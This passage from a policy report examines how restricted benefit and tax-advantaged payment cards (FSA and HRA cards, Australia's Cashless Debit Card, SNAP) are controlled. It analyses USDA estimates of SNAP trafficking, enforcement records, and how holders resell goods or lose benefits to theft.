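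Despite this tolerance, the IRS refused to let employers check only a sample of charges. In the 2003 ruling, it considered an employer that reviewed 20 percent of otherwise unproven dental charges above $100 and 5 percent of doctors' charges below $150. The employer ignored charges below a low threshold, such as $25, as well as round amounts, which it assumed were copayments. The IRS held that because this plan did not substantiate every claim, all its payments were taxable. Copayment matching is allowed, even though it can be wrong about a particular charge, because it compares every charge with a figure that the employer has verified for that employee's health plan.

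The ruling invited suggestions for other statistical methods that would give "a high degree of certainty." A payer that only wanted to keep misuse low might well prefer sampling, since it costs less and still deters misuse. The IRS rejected this version of sampling because the tax exemption depends on the purpose of each payment, not on the average honesty of cardholders.

### Recovering an unproven charge

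When no automatic method works, the card payment still goes through, but the plan treats it as conditional until the employee sends in a receipt showing the product or service, the date and the amount. If the proof doesn't come, the employer has to get the money back. The IRS calls this arrangement "pay and chase." A proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2007), which the IRS was still citing as a proposal in 2018, sets out the steps for an improper payment:

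1. The employer deactivates the card until it has recovered the money. The employee can still claim for other expenses by submitting receipts.
2. The employer demands repayment.
3. If the employee does not repay, the employer deducts the amount from their pay, as far as the law allows.
4. The employer subtracts anything still outstanding from later claims. An employee who owes $200 and submits a valid claim for $250 receives $50.
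5. The employer treats whatever remains like any other debt to the business.

The 2003 ruling listed blocking the card only as an additional measure, after the steps for recovering the money. By 2007 blocking the card was the first step, which gives employees a strong reason to look for the receipt. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Information Letters Address Substantiation Rules for Health FSA Debit Card Programs* describes a letter about someone who lost the use of a card for failing to provide the documents. The IRS confirmed that the administrator must deactivate the card if proof doesn't arrive in time. The rule covers missing paperwork as well as misuse, so someone who spent every dollar on medical care can still lose the use of the card.

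For child care accounts, the IRS requires proof of the expense before the employer can release the money. In one IRS example, a day care center charges $250 at the start of each week, and the employee sets aside $96.15 of weekly pay. The card starts empty. After the first week of care, the employee submits the center's statement and the employer loads $96.15, which goes toward the second week's bill. Later payments to the same center need no new statement unless the amount rises. This leaves little money to recover, but the family has to pay the first $250 itself, which would be impossible for many people who depend on a benefit to buy food.

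### Blocked sellers in Australia

Australia's older welfare card, the BasicsCard, worked only in shops that had signed an agreement with the government. Its successor, the Cashless Debit Card, worked everywhere that the issuer, Indue, had not blocked. The Department of Social Services' *Cashless Debit Card Final Assessment Regulation Impact Statement* (2020) compares about 17,000 merchants for the BasicsCard with more than 900,000 terminals for the Cashless Debit Card. A merchant can have several terminals, but the difference in reach was still very large.

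Indue used merchant category codes (MCCs) to block purchases at bottle shops, casinos and betting shops. Cash withdrawals were simpler to stop because the issuer receives them as a different type of transaction from purchases. Cardholders could therefore check their balance at a cash machine but not withdraw money.

Don Arthur of Australia's Parliamentary Library explains in *Replacing the BasicsCard* that Indue received the merchant's category but no data on the products. The card itself therefore could not detect a bottle of wine among the groceries, though many people imagined it would. The category codes also could not separate a hotel's meals from its beer, so the system blocked such mixed merchants by default. A hotel that wanted to accept the card signed an agreement not to sell restricted goods to cardholders, and usually set aside one terminal, perhaps in the bistro, for unrestricted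 goods. Indue unblocked only that terminal.

This meant that the system checked the terminal instead of the seller, but staff still had to use the right terminal and refuse to sell prohibited goods. The arrangement also took a lot of work. At the Foreshore Hotel Motel in Ceduna, Indue had to unblock each terminal by hand, and the department had to issue a legal determination so that staff could refuse sales (Arthur 2017). But the government could not leave every mixed merchant blocked, because supermarkets can sell alcohol in states such as Victoria, and blocking them could have left people in small towns with few affordable places to buy food.

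The BasicsCard barred tobacco and the Cashless Debit Card did not. Arthur suggests that the difference had more to do with the limits of the technology than with what the government wanted. Newsagents, petrol stations and convenience stores all sold cigarettes, and it might not have been practical to make agreements with every one of them.

The department responded with an item-level check, which it called product level blocking. If the till detects a restricted item and the PIN pad detects the card, the PIN pad cancels the payment. The customer can then remove the restricted items or pay for them another way. In a shop with an inventory system, an FSA card pays for the eligible part of a mixed basket, but this card pays for nothing until someone separates the goods. According to Services Australia's *SmartCard product level blocking*, the shop decides which products to flag, either individually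 or by whole store departments. Customers can still use the card to buy any restricted product the shop fails to flag.

The department was looking for software in June 2017 and wanted it by that October, but iTnews' *Centrelink's big cashless card upgrade gets stuck at the checkout* reports that it took another eight months to award the contract. A pilot at eight businesses began in December 2019, according to OpenGov Asia. In *Pilot project to improve Cashless Debit Card technology*, the minister, Ruston, said that major retailers such as Woolworths and Coles already blocked items automatically. The pilot was for smaller shops, but LS Retail's *Restricted Items and Merchants in Scope* shows that the software required a PIN pad connected to the till, which excluded shops whose staff type the total into a separate terminal.

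The SmartCard, which replaced the Cashless Debit Card in 2023, keeps this combination of blocked categories, agreements and item-level checks. According to SmartCard's *Merchants Overview*, individual businesses can also go on a blocked list, such as those that repeatedly help customers get around the rules. Merchants are told to accept the card only when the payment network is online.

Australia also has a check after the sale, which doesn't require holders to submit receipts. The Department of Social Services looked through Indue's transaction data for signs of workarounds. This can reveal only suspicious patterns, because the data show where people spent money but not what they bought.

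People can have trouble paying with a restricted card even when it works almost everywhere. In a survey of participants in the first two trial sites, the Department of Social Services' *Cashless Debit Card Trial Evaluation* (2017) found that 33 percent had had problems such as being unable to send money to children at boarding school or pay at a fair, swimming pool or canteen, down from 46 percent about nine months earlier. In many of these cases, the card's restrictions allowed the payment, but the seller took only cash.

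### Authorized stores in SNAP

SNAP authorizes each store to accept benefits instead of relying on MCCs, and an owner needs a separate permit for every location, as USDA's *SNAP Retailer Authorization* explains. USDA may visit at any time to see whether the store still carries enough food to qualify. This checks merchants more carefully than a four-digit code does, but an authorized supermarket still sells soap and beer, so the till has to sort the goods. USDA's *Retailer Criteria LOI Guidance* (2023) describes tills that identify eligible items and subtotal them, much as a pharmacy's inventory system does.

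A SNAP card would pay for the milk in the pharmacy basket but not the lens solution, the opposite of the FSA card. The Cashless Debit Card would have paid for both.

The largest difference is who answers for a mistake. SNAP shoppers don't need to send in receipts. USDA's *SNAP Retailer Notice* (2021) makes the store responsible for programming its till correctly and training its staff. A store that sells ineligible items may be fined or disqualified from SNAP, and may lose WIC as well. Eligibility can depend on small details. Under the ordinary federal rules, for example, an energy drink with a Nutrition Facts label is eligible, while one with a Supplement Facts label is not.

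NACS Magazine's *It's Not a SNAP*, written for convenience stores, calls a good till system the best first defense against a clerk's error. But the state restrictions have made programming the tills riskier. The food industry association FMI wants USDA to remove only stores that knowingly break the new rules, not those that accidentally miscode a product, according to BakeryandSnacks' *USDA 'two-strikes' rule on sweets sales threatens retailers accepting food assistance payments* (2026). The rules are also still changing. By 30 November 2026, USDA was listing a proposal from Iowa to restart its restriction in February 2027 and change the list of excluded foods in June, which would require updating every till in the state twice within months.

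### Blind spots and liability

Liability determines who has a reason to be careful. For example, an FSA holder who may have to repay a charge will keep the receipt.

| Control | What it can miss | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| MCC check, FSA and HRA cards | Ineligible services from a medical provider; wrong codes | The employee, who must prove the charge or repay it |
| MCC check, Cashless Debit Card | Restricted goods in a shop with an unblocked code | Usually nobody, since most shops had no agreement with the issuer |
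| Unblocked terminal in a mixed business | Restricted goods that staff sell through that terminal | The business, which may lose the right to accept the card |
| Product level blocking | Items the shop has not flagged | The business, which the program may block |
| 90 percent rule | Any non-medical item the pharmacy sells | The employee, who may need a receipt |
| Inventory system, FSA and HRA cards | Products the shop has classified wrongly | The employer, which must ensure that the plan meets IRS rules |
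| Copayment matching | An ineligible purchase that happens to cost the right amount | Usually nobody, since the charge counts as proved |
| Receipts after the sale | Real medical expenses with lost receipts | The employee, through loss of the card, pay deductions or debt |
| SNAP store authorization and till | Sales between inspections; products coded wrongly | The store, through a fine or loss of authorization |
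| HSA tax return | False reports that the IRS does not audit | The holder, through income tax and usually a further 20 percent |

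## Trafficking by retailers

Trafficking is the exchange of benefits for cash with a retailer's help. A till that checks every barcode can stop a customer from buying wine with a food card, but it can't stop a retailer from faking the sale. Of all forms of diversion, this is the one the US government has tried hardest to measure. Federal regulations also use the word for recipients reselling food and people stealing benefits, but USDA's estimates are about what happens at stores.

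### A sale without groceries

In GAO's example, a store gives a SNAP cardholder $50 in cash for a $100 charge to the card. Suppose the store's till has a perfect list of eligible products. The clerk scans $100 worth of rice, chicken and milk, and the till accepts every item. The cardholder enters a PIN and the payment goes through. The clerk then puts the food back on the shelf and gives the cardholder $50 from the drawer.

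The electronic record of this sale looks the same as a real one's, and so would an itemized receipt. A better product list wouldn't expose the fraud, because the record is false about whether the food left the store, which a barcode can't show.

The government pays the store $100 either way, so trafficking costs it nothing extra, but the household gets only half the value and the store keeps the rest. In *The Extent of Trafficking in The Food Stamp Program* (SNAP's former name), Macaluso (2003) thought few recipients would accept such a deal unless their need for cash was overwhelming.

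GAO also describes indirect trafficking. A shop owner pays a cardholder $50 for the use of a card with $100 on it, spends the $100 at another store, and resells the goods in their own shop, perhaps at a higher price. The second store has made an ordinary sale of eligible food, and its staff may not know that anything is wrong.

Only authorized retailers can redeem benefits for money from the government, so benefits must end up at an authorized store however often they are resold. USDA therefore measures trafficking at those stores. Macaluso acknowledges that the estimates leave out some trafficking, such as when an unauthorized restaurant buys benefits at a discount and spends them at a supermarket.

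### Two estimates for 2015–2017

*The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson 2021), a study for USDA, gives two sets of figures based on different definitions of a trafficking store. The broader definition includes any store that USDA permanently disqualified, whatever the reason, and may include some that were later cleared. The stricter one includes only stores whose recorded reason for disqualification was trafficking and whose disqualification still stood in September 2018.

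| | Broader definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits trafficked per year | $1.27 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Share of all benefits spent | 1.95% | 1.57% |
| Share of stores that trafficked | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Range when the sample of stores varies | $1.15–1.40 billion | $0.63–1.11 billion |

People often quote these figures in the wrong combination. USDA's summary page, *The Extent of Trafficking in SNAP*, gives the stricter percentages, 1.6 and 12.7, next to the broader amount of $1.27 billion. A 2025 Congressional Research Service summary also pairs 1.6 percent with $1.27 billion. Stores took in about $65.1 billion in benefits a year, so 1.6 percent would be about $1.0 billion.

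The same summary still listed 2015–2017 as the latest period, although the estimates are supposed to appear roughly every three years. The figures therefore come from a period when SNAP paid out about a third less per year than it did in fiscal year 2025.

### Which stores traffic

The rate varies enormously by type of store. These figures use the broader definition.

| Type of store | Share of benefits spent there | Share of those benefits trafficked | Share of stores that trafficked |
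|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarkets | 82.6% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Large groceries | 2.1% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Medium-sized groceries | 2.1% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Small groceries | 1.3% | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Convenience stores | 5.5% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| Specialty food stores | 1.1% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Combination and other stores | 5.3% | 6.2% | 7.2% |

Small stores, meaning every category below large groceries, took about 15 percent of benefits but accounted for over 95 percent of the trafficking, and convenience stores alone accounted for half. Wilson's table lists the trafficking rate for large groceries as 0.13 percent, but the dollar amounts beside it give 1.3 percent.

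One likely reason is that the owner of a corner shop who traffics $100 receives the government's $100 directly, while at a supermarket it goes to the company. A dishonest supermarket clerk has to take both the holder's $50 and their own $50 out of the drawer, leaving it $100 short at the end of the shift. Stores owned by publicly traded companies took 47 percent of benefits, and their estimated trafficking rate was 0.1 percent. Macaluso found the same pattern earlier and suspected that ownership stands in for aspects of management that are hard to measure.

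The supermarket figure is less reliable than it looks, however, because it rests on four trafficking supermarkets in a sample of 879. Under the stricter definition, the sample had none, and the estimate for supermarkets nationwide is exactly zero. USDA also looks less for trafficking in big stores. GAO reports that USDA leaves supermarkets and superstores off its list of suspicious stores because officials think these companies have their own controls.

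Trafficking is more common in poor areas, but how much more depends on the definition. Where over 30 percent of households are poor, the rate is 5.8 percent of benefits under the broader definition and 2.3 percent under the stricter one. Where fewer than 10 percent are poor, the rate is about 0.5 percent under both. The poorest areas may have more people who need cash urgently, or more small shops, or both, and these comparisons don't separate the two explanations.

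### From suspicious stores to a national figure

USDA has never tested a random sample of stores for trafficking. Wilson starts with 24,484 stores that investigators had visited or whose card transactions had raised suspicion. Of these, 5,536 (22.6 percent) had trafficked. Applying that percentage to all stores nationwide would overstate trafficking, because suspicious stores are overrepresented in the sample.

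To reduce the bias, Wilson gives each store a weight. Supermarkets are 13 percent of all stores but under 4 percent of the sample, so each sampled supermarket gets a larger weight. Wilson adjusts the weights repeatedly until the weighted sample matches the national totals on five characteristics: type of store, ownership, amount of SNAP business, and the poverty and urbanization of the neighborhood. This lowers the estimated share of stores that traffic from 22.6 to 14.3 percent.

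Weighting can correct for these five characteristics, but not for suspicion. If two convenience stores on the same street have the same owner type and SNAP sales, but only one has a run of strange transactions, only that one is in the sample, and the method uses it to represent both. This pushes the estimate up. But some owners traffic only with customers they know, and investigators often can't catch them, which pushes the estimate down. Wilson thinks the estimate is too high overall.

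Under the stricter definition, estimated trafficking at combination and other stores rises from $214 million to $263 million, although a stricter definition should lower every figure. Wilson says both definitions use the same pool of suspicious stores, but the tables show only 22,309 stores in the second pool, with 152 supermarkets instead of 879. Different pools produce different weights, so the change in definition does not fully explain the drop from $1.27 billion to $1.02 billion.

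A random sample would settle much of this. USDA considered one but rejected it because of the cost. GAO gives an estimate of $11.5 million to $38 million, compared with about $67,000 for the 2012–2014 study. As a cheaper improvement, GAO suggested testing whether the scores USDA already gives stores for suspicious behavior could help correct the bias.

GAO's main complaint was that USDA presented its estimates as precise numbers and described their uncertainty only in the appendices. For 2012–2014, the headline figure was about $1 billion a year, but the appendices indicated it could be anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion. USDA said it would move this information into the body of the next report. Wilson's main tables include the ranges from varying the sample, but the alternative assumptions, which matter far more, are still in an appendix.

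Those alternatives concern the suspicious stores that USDA looked at and cleared. Leaving them out of the sample raises the broader estimate for 2015–2017 to $2.0 billion. Assuming that 18 percent of them were trafficking raises it to $4.3 billion, or 6.6 percent of benefits. The second assumption is rather extreme because it adds about 14,600 trafficking stores, which would have to traffic, on average, seven times as much as the stores in the main estimate.

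### The 90 percent assumption

An investigation can show that a store trafficked, but not how much of its SNAP business was trafficking. USDA assumes 90 percent for small trafficking stores and 40 percent for large ones. According to GAO, these figures come from conversations with investigators in the 1990s. The investigators disagreed about the true percentages, since a trafficking store could have one dishonest employee or be entirely a front. They generally agreed that 90 and 40 were too high, but USDA preferred to overestimate.

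We can work backward from Wilson's results to see how much depends on this. The small stores that trafficked took in about $1,349 million in benefits a year, and the large ones about $143 million. The broader estimate is therefore:

0.90 × $1,349 million + 0.40 × $143 million = $1,271 million

If the figure for small stores were 45 percent instead of 90, the estimate would fall to about $664 million, or 1.0 percent of benefits. The stricter estimate would fall to about $513 million, or 0.8 percent. No evidence supports 45 percent either, but it is at least as plausible as 90 for a shop that sells real groceries to most of its customers.

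Assuming that a larger share of the benefits spent at these stores was trafficked would raise the estimate only a little. Even if every benefit dollar spent there had been trafficked, the total would be $1.49 billion, or 2.3 percent. The much higher figures in the appendices come entirely from uncertainty about how many stores traffic.

The share of stores does not depend on the 90 percent assumption, but a store counts as trafficking for the whole period after a single proven case. "One store in seven" therefore includes shops where one clerk trafficked benefits once.

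GAO recommended checking the assumption against transaction data from stores known to have trafficked. USDA's inspector general already uses a similar method to work out the amounts in criminal cases, but USDA officials told GAO that they had no plans to run this check. Wilson still used 90 and 40 in a study published almost three years later, and wrote that no empirical evidence supports them. For now, 1 to 2 percent of benefits is a reasonable summary, though it would be too low if USDA had wrongly cleared many stores.

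### Did electronic cards reduce trafficking?

Paper food coupons could pass from hand to hand like cash. A card needs a terminal and a PIN, and each sale leaves a record of the store, time and amount. As expected, estimates of trafficking fell at first as cards replaced paper.

| Period | Share of benefits trafficked | Evidence behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3.8% | Undercover visits |
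| 1996–1998 | 3.5% | Undercover visits |
| 1999–2002 | 1.8% | Undercover visits |
| 1999–2002 | 2.5% | Undercover visits and cases from card data |
| 2002–2005 | 1.0% | As above, plus a wider list of suspicious stores |
| 2006–2008 | 1.0% | Same |
| 2009–2011 | 1.3% | Same |
| 2012–2014 | 1.5% | Same |
| 2015–2017 | 1.95% | Same, broader definition |

The first study in this series, by Macaluso, gives an overall trafficking rate of 3.8 percent for 1993. Its rate for small stores was 13.0 percent, which has probably been mistaken for the overall rate where the study is cited as finding 13 percent.

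Between 1993 and 1999–2002, annual trafficking fell by $422 million, from $815 million to $393 million. Macaluso attributed 57 percent of the fall to the program shrinking from $21 billion in benefits a year to $15 billion, and another 20 percent to recipients doing more of their shopping at supermarkets. The remaining 23 percent, or $98 million, reflects all other causes, including any effect of cards.

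This understates the possible role of cards, because a smaller program reduces the dollars trafficked but not the percentage. Excluding program size, other causes account for a little over half of the remaining decline, and the move to supermarkets accounts for the rest. But those other causes include better investigations and their deterrent effect as well as cards, and Macaluso says the data did not allow a direct test of cards.

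Cards may also have made trafficking harder to catch in person. The share of undercover investigations that found it fell from 21 percent in 1994 to 7 percent in 2002. This could mean that fewer stores were trafficking, or that investigators' old methods worked less well without coupons. The second possibility is one reason to trust the 2.5 percent figure for 1999–2002 more than the 1.8 percent figure, which relies on undercover investigations alone.

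The next drop, from 2.5 to 1.0 percent, coincides with a change in method. Until then, USDA had kept no record of stores whose transactions looked odd but turned out to have an innocent explanation. The 2002–2005 sample included such stores, and the list covered almost a fifth of all retailers. Adding innocent stores lowers the measured rate even if nobody changes their behavior.

After that, the rate almost doubled while recipients were using cards. Wilson points to the growth in convenience stores, from 38 percent of authorized stores in 2006–2008 to 49 percent in 2015–2017. This is weak evidence because there are only four periods to compare, and the estimated share of convenience stores that traffic also rose between the last two periods, from 19.4 to 20.9 percent. More enforcement could also have contributed. According to GAO, USDA's permanent disqualifications for trafficking nearly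 doubled between fiscal years 2007 and 2017. Catching a larger share of offenders raises the estimate even if their number stays the same.

Cards probably reduced trafficking in the 1990s, though nobody has shown by how much, and they did not end it. Their more certain benefit is that they leave a record of transactions, which USDA now uses to decide which retailers to investigate.

### Transaction monitoring and undercover purchases

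USDA scans about 250 million SNAP transactions a month with a system called ALERT. A statistical model scores each store on how likely it is to be trafficking. Stores that score above a threshold and meet other criteria, such as a minimum amount of monthly SNAP business, go on the Watch List. Analysts add other stores based on tips from the public or their own searches, then decide which stores to examine first.

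A common sign of trafficking is purchases that are too large for the type of store. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SNAP customers at corner shops in an area typically spend $12, but one shop has dozens of sales of around $95 each month. The analyst compares that shop with similar stores in the same ZIP code and looks at what it stocks. A shop with three shelves of chips and canned soup is unlikely to have so many $95 sales, though a butcher who sells meat in bulk could.

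Monitoring catches trafficking that looks unusual. A careful owner could make the record look much more like ordinary shopping by charging smaller amounts over more visits, though this would take extra time and effort. Monitoring is still better than a visit by a stranger at finding owners who deal only with people they know, because their sales go through the same system as everyone else's.

Undercover work is more direct. An investigator or informant goes into the shop with a SNAP card and tries to sell benefits for cash. USDA also has agreements that let police in 28 states use SNAP cards in their own investigations. GAO counted 1,955 cases under these agreements from fiscal year 2012 to 2018. They led to 139 permanent disqualifications, and 69 percent of the cases ended with no further action.

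USDA's inspector general can take over a case to seek criminal charges, but a prosecution takes time to prepare, and the store may go on trafficking in the meantime. Under a revised agreement, USDA can pursue stores with SNAP sales below a certain amount without waiting for the inspector general's clearance. Convictions from the inspector general's investigations rose from 79 in fiscal year 2007 to 311 in 2017.

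### Disqualification

If the evidence comes from transaction data, USDA sends the store a charge letter that lists the suspicious sales. The owner can respond before USDA decides, then ask for an administrative review, and then go to federal court. These steps matter because no one has seen the money change hands, and the owner has to find an innocent explanation for the pattern.

A shop that sells a restricted soda gets a warning letter the first time, but a shop that traffics normally loses its SNAP authorization permanently. Owners who already had an effective training program to prevent violations may instead pay a fine and stay in the program. This option makes sense for a business with one dishonest clerk, but USDA rarely grants it. NACS Magazine reports that only six of the 795 stores sanctioned for trafficking in fiscal year 2024 avoided permanent disqualification this way.

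A trafficking store's chance of being caught seems fairly low. Wilson's stricter definition gives an estimate of 39,474 trafficking stores over three years, and the sample contains 5,026 stores that USDA had disqualified for trafficking. If that figure is right, USDA removed about one in eight, though Wilson suspects the estimate is too high, which would make the share larger.

Disqualification also leaves the owner with the profits already made. For a shop that actually sells little food to SNAP customers, the main loss is the trafficking income. GAO therefore urged USDA to impose larger fines. Congress had allowed USDA in 2008 to fine a store as well as disqualify it. In 2012 USDA proposed fines based on a store's monthly SNAP sales, which it expected to total $174 million a year, but it had still not adopted the rule when GAO reported in late 2018. In fiscal year 2017 USDA assessed less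 than $100,000 in fines for trafficking.

Some disqualified owners also got back into the program. In 2013 the inspector general reported that they had transferred their stores to spouses, relatives or employees. USDA now asks high-risk applicants for extra documents, such as a bank letter that names who can sign on the store's accounts. An applicant is high-risk if, for example, USDA permanently disqualified an earlier store at the same address. USDA's policy was to review certain high-risk stores every year, but GAO found that it was reviewing all stores on the same five-year cycle.

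Stocking rules are another way to keep likely traffickers out, since a shop with hardly any food can offer benefit recipients little besides cash. In 2006 a store could generally qualify with 12 food items, and by 2018 it needed 36. USDA (2026) announced a stricter rule in May 2026, which it presented as a way to offer recipients more nutritious food and reduce fraud.

### USDA's enforcement figures for 2025 and 2026

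USDA has recently publicized its enforcement much more than its estimates. For fiscal year 2025, USDA's *Break the Rules, Pay the Price* reports 2,136 disqualifications, $12.5 million in fines and penalties, and 1,463 warning letters. These totals cover all violations, including false applications and sales of ineligible items, so we can't use them to count the stores that trafficked.

The same problem affects the 2026 operations. USDA announced a crackdown with Ohio in June and another in Los Angeles in July. In September it announced "Operation SNAP Back" in New York City, in which hundreds of undercover investigations led to action against 170 retailers, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *USDA's Operation SNAP Back Hits the Five Boroughs* (2026). *Government crackdown on fraudulent SNAP retailers (NYC)* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the charges included both trafficking and selling alcohol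 and non-food items for benefits, so some of the 170 may not have trafficked benefits at all.

In April, USDA said that since 1 October 2025 it had disqualified 1,562 retailers and disabled 760 illegal card terminals, and that this had prevented nearly $835 million in fraudulent transactions (Alpha News' *USDA disqualifies 1,562 retailers, prevents $835 million in fraudulent SNAP transactions*). That is about $360,000 for each retailer or terminal. In Wilson's broader estimate, small stores that trafficked averaged about $27,000 in trafficking a year.

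Both figures could be right. USDA may have caught unusually large offenders, an illegal terminal may handle far more money than a corner shop, and benefits have grown since 2017. But a prevented transaction never took place, so the $835 million must be a projection. It could include several future years, or all of a store's SNAP sales, and either would make it a poor guide to the amount of trafficking.

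Two other figures often cited in the same debate measure something other than trafficking. In May, USDA (2026) reported at least $3 billion a year of "potential fraud, waste, and abuse," based on eligibility data from 29 state agencies. In June it put the payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.6 percent. That rate counts overpayments and underpayments by states and excludes trafficking. If a caseworker misreads a pay slip and a family gets $80 a month too much, that is a payment error even if the family spends all of it on groceries. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* describes the dispute over whether to call such errors fraud.

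## Resale, exchange and theft

A SNAP household can turn its benefits into cash without finding a dishonest shop. It can buy $50 worth of groceries at an honest supermarket and sell them to a neighbor. The checkout system has no grounds to reject the purchase, and the sale record is accurate because the food did leave the store. USDA's monitoring is unlikely to detect the resale, since it looks for shops with odd transactions and this supermarket has none.

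Resale is the simplest of these methods. In an exchange, the holder uses the card to pay for someone else's shopping and takes cash or alcohol in return. Holders can also sell the card, lend it for a fee, return goods for a refund, or return empty bottles for the deposit. In a theft, an outsider takes the value and the holder gets nothing.

### What SNAP allows and forbids

Each of the methods open to a SNAP holder closely resembles something that the rules allow.

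| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Buying groceries with benefits and spending the freed cash on beer | Buying groceries with benefits in order to sell them |
| Giving a friend the card and PIN to shop for the household | Letting a friend buy their own food with the card in return for cash |
| Drinking bottled water and returning the bottle for the deposit | Buying bottled water, pouring it away and returning the bottle for the deposit |
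| Returning food for a refund to the card | Taking the refund in cash |

The first row describes ordinary fungibility, which works only for a household that would otherwise have spent its own cash on food. Other holders need someone else who was going to spend cash on food. If a neighbor was about to buy $50 of groceries with cash, the holder can pay for them by card and take the $50. The neighbor loses nothing, so friends and relatives may do this without a discount. The rules allow this kind of substitution only within a single household.

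A holder who sells a card can report it lost and ask for another, so households that request too many replacements are monitored and sent notices (Food and Nutrition Service, 2026). In 2012 USDA proposed letting states withhold a new card until the household made contact. States that did so would have to protect homeless, elderly and disabled people, who may lose cards repeatedly without committing fraud. Victims of repeated card theft also need many replacements, so they can look like sellers.

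### Infant formula

A good is easy to resell if it is valuable for its size, keeps for months and has a brand that buyers already trust. A can of powdered infant formula is small, expensive and slow to spoil, whereas a gallon of fresh milk is heavy, costs a few dollars and soon goes bad. The brand matters especially for formula because a parent buying a sealed can from a stranger has little else to judge it by.

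WIC makes the brand of formula even more standard. The program buys over half of the infant formula in the US, according to GAO's *WIC Infant Formula* (2025), and states generally contract with a single supplier. Someone with a spare can of the contract brand can therefore find many local parents whose babies already drink it, though many of those parents get it free from WIC.

A mother whose baby depends on formula has little reason to sell it, since she would have to replace it at the shop price. Most of the formula offered for resale probably comes from families with some left over, for example because the baby is partly breastfed. GAO's *Nutrition Assistance* (2014) reports that USDA reduced the amounts for partly breastfed babies and for older ones. USDA did this for nutritional reasons and to encourage breastfeeding, but the change may also have left families with less to sell.

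Nobody has measured how often WIC families sell formula. GAO monitored one classified-ads website in four metropolitan areas for 30 days and found 2,726 ads for formula. In two of the ads, the seller identified it as WIC formula. Another 346 ads, or 13 percent, matched the brand, type, container size and amount that WIC provides, but the sellers didn't say where the formula came from.

That sample could include well over two WIC sales. It could also include far fewer than 346, because parents outside WIC buy the same cans in the same shops, and GAO did not investigate individual sellers. Even an exact count would not show what share of families sell, since one person can post several advertisements and others sell to people they know without advertising.

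The other evidence is just as thin. In GAO's *Nutrition Assistance* (2015), officials from five of 12 states said they had found participants offering WIC formula online. A 1999 GAO study found few documented cases nationwide and generally low rates of fraud by participants, compared with a relatively high rate among shops. Some sellers may not have known they were breaking a rule. Of 25 state manuals GAO reviewed in 2014, seven did not require clinic staff to tell families about the ban. USDA told states in April 2015 that it expected them to inform families, but GAO noted that USDA had still not assessed the national extent of the sales.

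WIC also tries to limit who can buy the formula back. Federal rules require each state to keep a list of licensed wholesalers, distributors and retailers, along with manufacturers registered with the Food and Drug Administration, and WIC shops may buy formula only from sources on that list. Someone who has collected 300 cans from families or shoplifters can't legally sell them to the shops that do the most formula business. Inspectors can check compliance by comparing a shop's invoices with its sales. The rule doesn't affect a mother who sells two cans to another mother, or a shop that doesn't take WIC.

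### Workarounds for the Australian card

The Cashless Debit Card could buy almost anything, so its holders could resell a much wider range of goods. In University of Adelaide interviews, many participants and people who worked with them described workarounds that appeared soon after the card was introduced. One participant in Ceduna said this took about three months.

Interviewees in all three trial sites most often mentioned trading, in which people bought food, cigarettes, fuel or electrical goods with the card and sold them for cash or alcohol. The evaluation also reports that people exchanged food for alcohol with visitors who had cash. Some people sold their cards or let others use them. One participant in the East Kimberley described sitting at the shops and telling passers-by, "I got money on the white card, I just need extra cash."

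Interviewees in the Goldfields region said people returned goods for refunds, or bought gift cards and exchanged them for cash or alcohol. Some said retailers inside or outside the trial sites would still sell alcohol on the card. The department blocked merchants it caught helping people get around the restrictions.

The evaluation's list of workarounds also includes ways of getting cash that don't divert money from the card. People in Ceduna and the East Kimberley carved boab nuts or painted canvases and sold them, which interviewees considered a good result. Others bought alcohol with mining royalties, which were paid in cash and never went on the card. Interviewees in each site also suggested that some women sold sex for money to buy drugs and alcohol, though they said this also happened before the card. These other sources of cash help explain why limiting welfare cash may not limit drinking,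 but they are not failures of the card's checks.

The interviews show that the methods existed and that people in different places knew about them, but not what share of holders used them. People who repeat what they have heard about their neighbors can also make a practice seem more common than it is. The survey of participants doesn't give a rate either. In its free-text boxes, 118 of the 3,684 people who wrote about a problem mentioned "gaming the system" or "humbugging," which means pressing relatives for money. That figure combines two different complaints and counts only the people who chose to bring them up.

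### What a discount measures

People who sell restricted goods usually get less than the shop price. Suppose a mother with WIC benefits sells a $20 can of formula for $12, a discount of 40 percent.

If a mother sells a $20 can of formula for $12 because her baby has just stopped drinking it, she gains $12, the buyer saves $8, and both are better off. But if her baby still needs formula and she sells the can to pay an electricity bill due on Friday, she has to buy another for $20 the next week, so she has in effect borrowed $12 for a week and paid back $20.

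The 40 percent discount shows the price of turning that can into cash on that day, which depends on the buyer's risk and trouble and on how urgently the buyer and seller want the deal. It also suggests that the can was worth no more than about $12 to her at the time. Because the discount is the same in both cases, it doesn't measure how much the sale hurt the seller. It also doesn't measure how many cans families sell, or the loss to WIC, which paid for one can whether or not it was sold.

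For a holder who wants a particular forbidden good, the discount works like a price increase. A participant in the East Kimberley told the University of Adelaide that people gave their cards to illegal alcohol sellers and paid $100 or more for what cost $50 in a bottle shop. That is a discount of at least half, about the same as in GAO's example of SNAP trafficking. A card that people can get around may therefore still make drinking twice as expensive. Some drinkers would buy less. Those who bought the same amount would have less left for food and would be worse off than without the card.

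### Theft from SNAP cards

A thief who gets into a SNAP account, like a holder who wants cash, can spend the money only on food. Hager (2026) describes one crew of thieves in *Scammers Steal SNAP Benefits With Skimmers, but Congress Won’t Act*, an investigation for the news organization ProPublica. In October 2022, two men and two women bought 3,960 cans of Red Bull and 720 cans of Monster Energy from a store in San Diego, paying the $10,747.05 bill with 25 cards that carried other people's SNAP data. Over three months, the crew spent at least $305,274.52 on energy drinks, using accounts and PINs stolen from at least 174 people across the country. They sold the drinks online or to smaller stores.

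Energy drinks have most of the qualities that make formula easy to resell. They were also eligible food, so the limit on what SNAP can buy did not stop the crew from buying them. The limit only restricts which products can be bought, and the card and PIN are the only check on whether the buyer has a right to the benefits. The limit probably made the theft less profitable, since the crew had to move pallets of cans and find buyers for them, but the victims still lost their benefits. Several states now bar the purchase of energy drinks with SNAP, but thieves can switch to another product that keeps well and has a familiar brand.

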